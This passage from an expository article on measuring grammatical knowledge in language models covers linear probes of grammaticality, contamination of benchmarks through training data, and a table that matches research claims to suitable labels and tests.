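The probe did better than string probability in every row except the Dutch pairs. On three sets of sentences that differed in plausibility but not in grammar, it did worse than string probability, as a probe for grammar should. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability, at about 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the model and benchmark.

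On the Russian benchmark, unacceptable sentences tended to be slightly more probable than acceptable ones, possibly because many of the unacceptable ones came from translation and paraphrasing programs, which are built to produce likely strings of words. Outside English, the probe did best on ScaLA, whose builders also made errors by deleting and swapping words. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognize the kinds of errors its builders' program makes, but differences between the languages could also explain the result.

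Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence by where its internal state lies along that direction.

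They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 contrasts. It succeeded on 13% of them in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B, the largest. The standard for success was modest, since a probe only had to beat one trained on shuffled labels by five percentage points. But a probe this simple can do little more than reveal a distinction that is already present.

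Li and Kim then tested whether the probe was detecting something other than grammar:

- **Probability:** They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, this should have ruined them, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.
- **Plausibility:** They fitted probes to plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by about one point on average.
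- **Other properties:** Probes for grammar also succeeded on 11% of tests involving properties such as plausibility, truth and vividness, compared with 56% of tests on grammatical contrasts. When the researchers removed the component that the two kinds of probe shared, the grammar probes worked almost as well as before.

This is good evidence that larger models represent something close to grammaticality, largely separate from probability and plausibility. It doesn't show which norm they represent, because the benchmarks consist mainly of errors, such as faulty agreement, that speakers, linguists and school grammars all reject. Researchers could test the probes on sentences like "Cars are sure expensive anymore" or "Maria tat ein Buch lesen". If a probe grouped these with the ungrammatical sentences, the model's internal distinction would be closer to the standard language than to the full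 range of what its speakers can say.

### Answers in the training data

A model's training data may also have included the test. Li and Kim point out that training text can include conversations about language learning and papers on grammaticality, including the BLiMP paper itself. They avoided chat models for this reason, but they did not measure the effect and say that doing so properly would require carefully checked training data.

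The risk is greater for labels from public sources, such as the Quebec office's online guide and linguistics textbooks. A model trained on these sources could answer a direct question by reproducing a memorized verdict.

Usage guides in the training data may improve scores based on string probability less. A guide prints both the accepted and rejected versions of a sentence, so training on it could make both more probable. The effect on their relative probability would depend on how often each version appeared and whether the model had learned to connect the rejected one with a warning.

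Whether this kind of exposure is a problem depends on what the researchers want to claim. People learn many codified norms from books, so a model that learned a rule from the office's guide knows part of the formal standard. It should then be able to apply the rule to sentences outside the guide. Benchmark builders can check this by writing new examples for each rule and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sentences. They can also use articles that the authority published after the model's training cutoff.

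Exposure to the rules themselves is a more serious problem for the claim that a model learned grammar from ordinary text, as children learn it from ordinary speech. Testing the model on new sentences doesn't solve this problem, because the model may be applying a rule from a textbook in its training data.

Models can also influence the labels. In the study with damaged sentences, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to check their training data. It accepted about 94% of the originals and rejected about 94% of the damaged versions. This is a reasonable check for such crude errors, but if builders rely on a model to approve labels for subtler ones, a high score may show only that the tested model agrees with the model that approved the labels.

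### Matching the label to the claim

A researcher can make at least three different claims about a model's knowledge of a language, and each needs its own labels and test:

| Claim | Suitable labels | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the formal standard.** | An authority's rulings, applied to new sentences | A direct question that names the standard, such as formal written German |
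| **The model judges sentences as a speech community does.** | Votes or ratings from members of that community, including their disagreements | A comparison of differences in probability with differences in ratings |
| **The model agrees with linguistic theory.** | Linguists' labels for constructions where the theory makes a clear prediction | Pairs with closely matched meanings, or a probe tested on new constructions |

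The French negation pair shows why these claims need separate scores. A model's preference for the version with "ne" matches the formal standard but may not match how people speak in casual conversation. A linguist who describes both varieties would accept both sentences, so the pair has no right answer for the third claim and does not belong in a test of that claim.

A model's purpose also affects which errors matter. *Language models and psychological sciences* argues that an assistant should be reliable and free of errors, whereas a psychological model's errors can be as informative as its accuracy. Speakers tend to accept "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", although a verb is missing. A writing aid should flag the sentence, but a model of how people judge sentences should accept it about as often as they do.

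The percentages in all these studies will soon be out of date. GPT-4 was the newest model in the exchange over direct questions, and the two probe studies of 2026 used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Developers have since released far stronger systems, which may match nearly every label in an older benchmark. If speakers dispute 13% of a benchmark's labels, a model with a perfect score would contradict them on 13% of the items.
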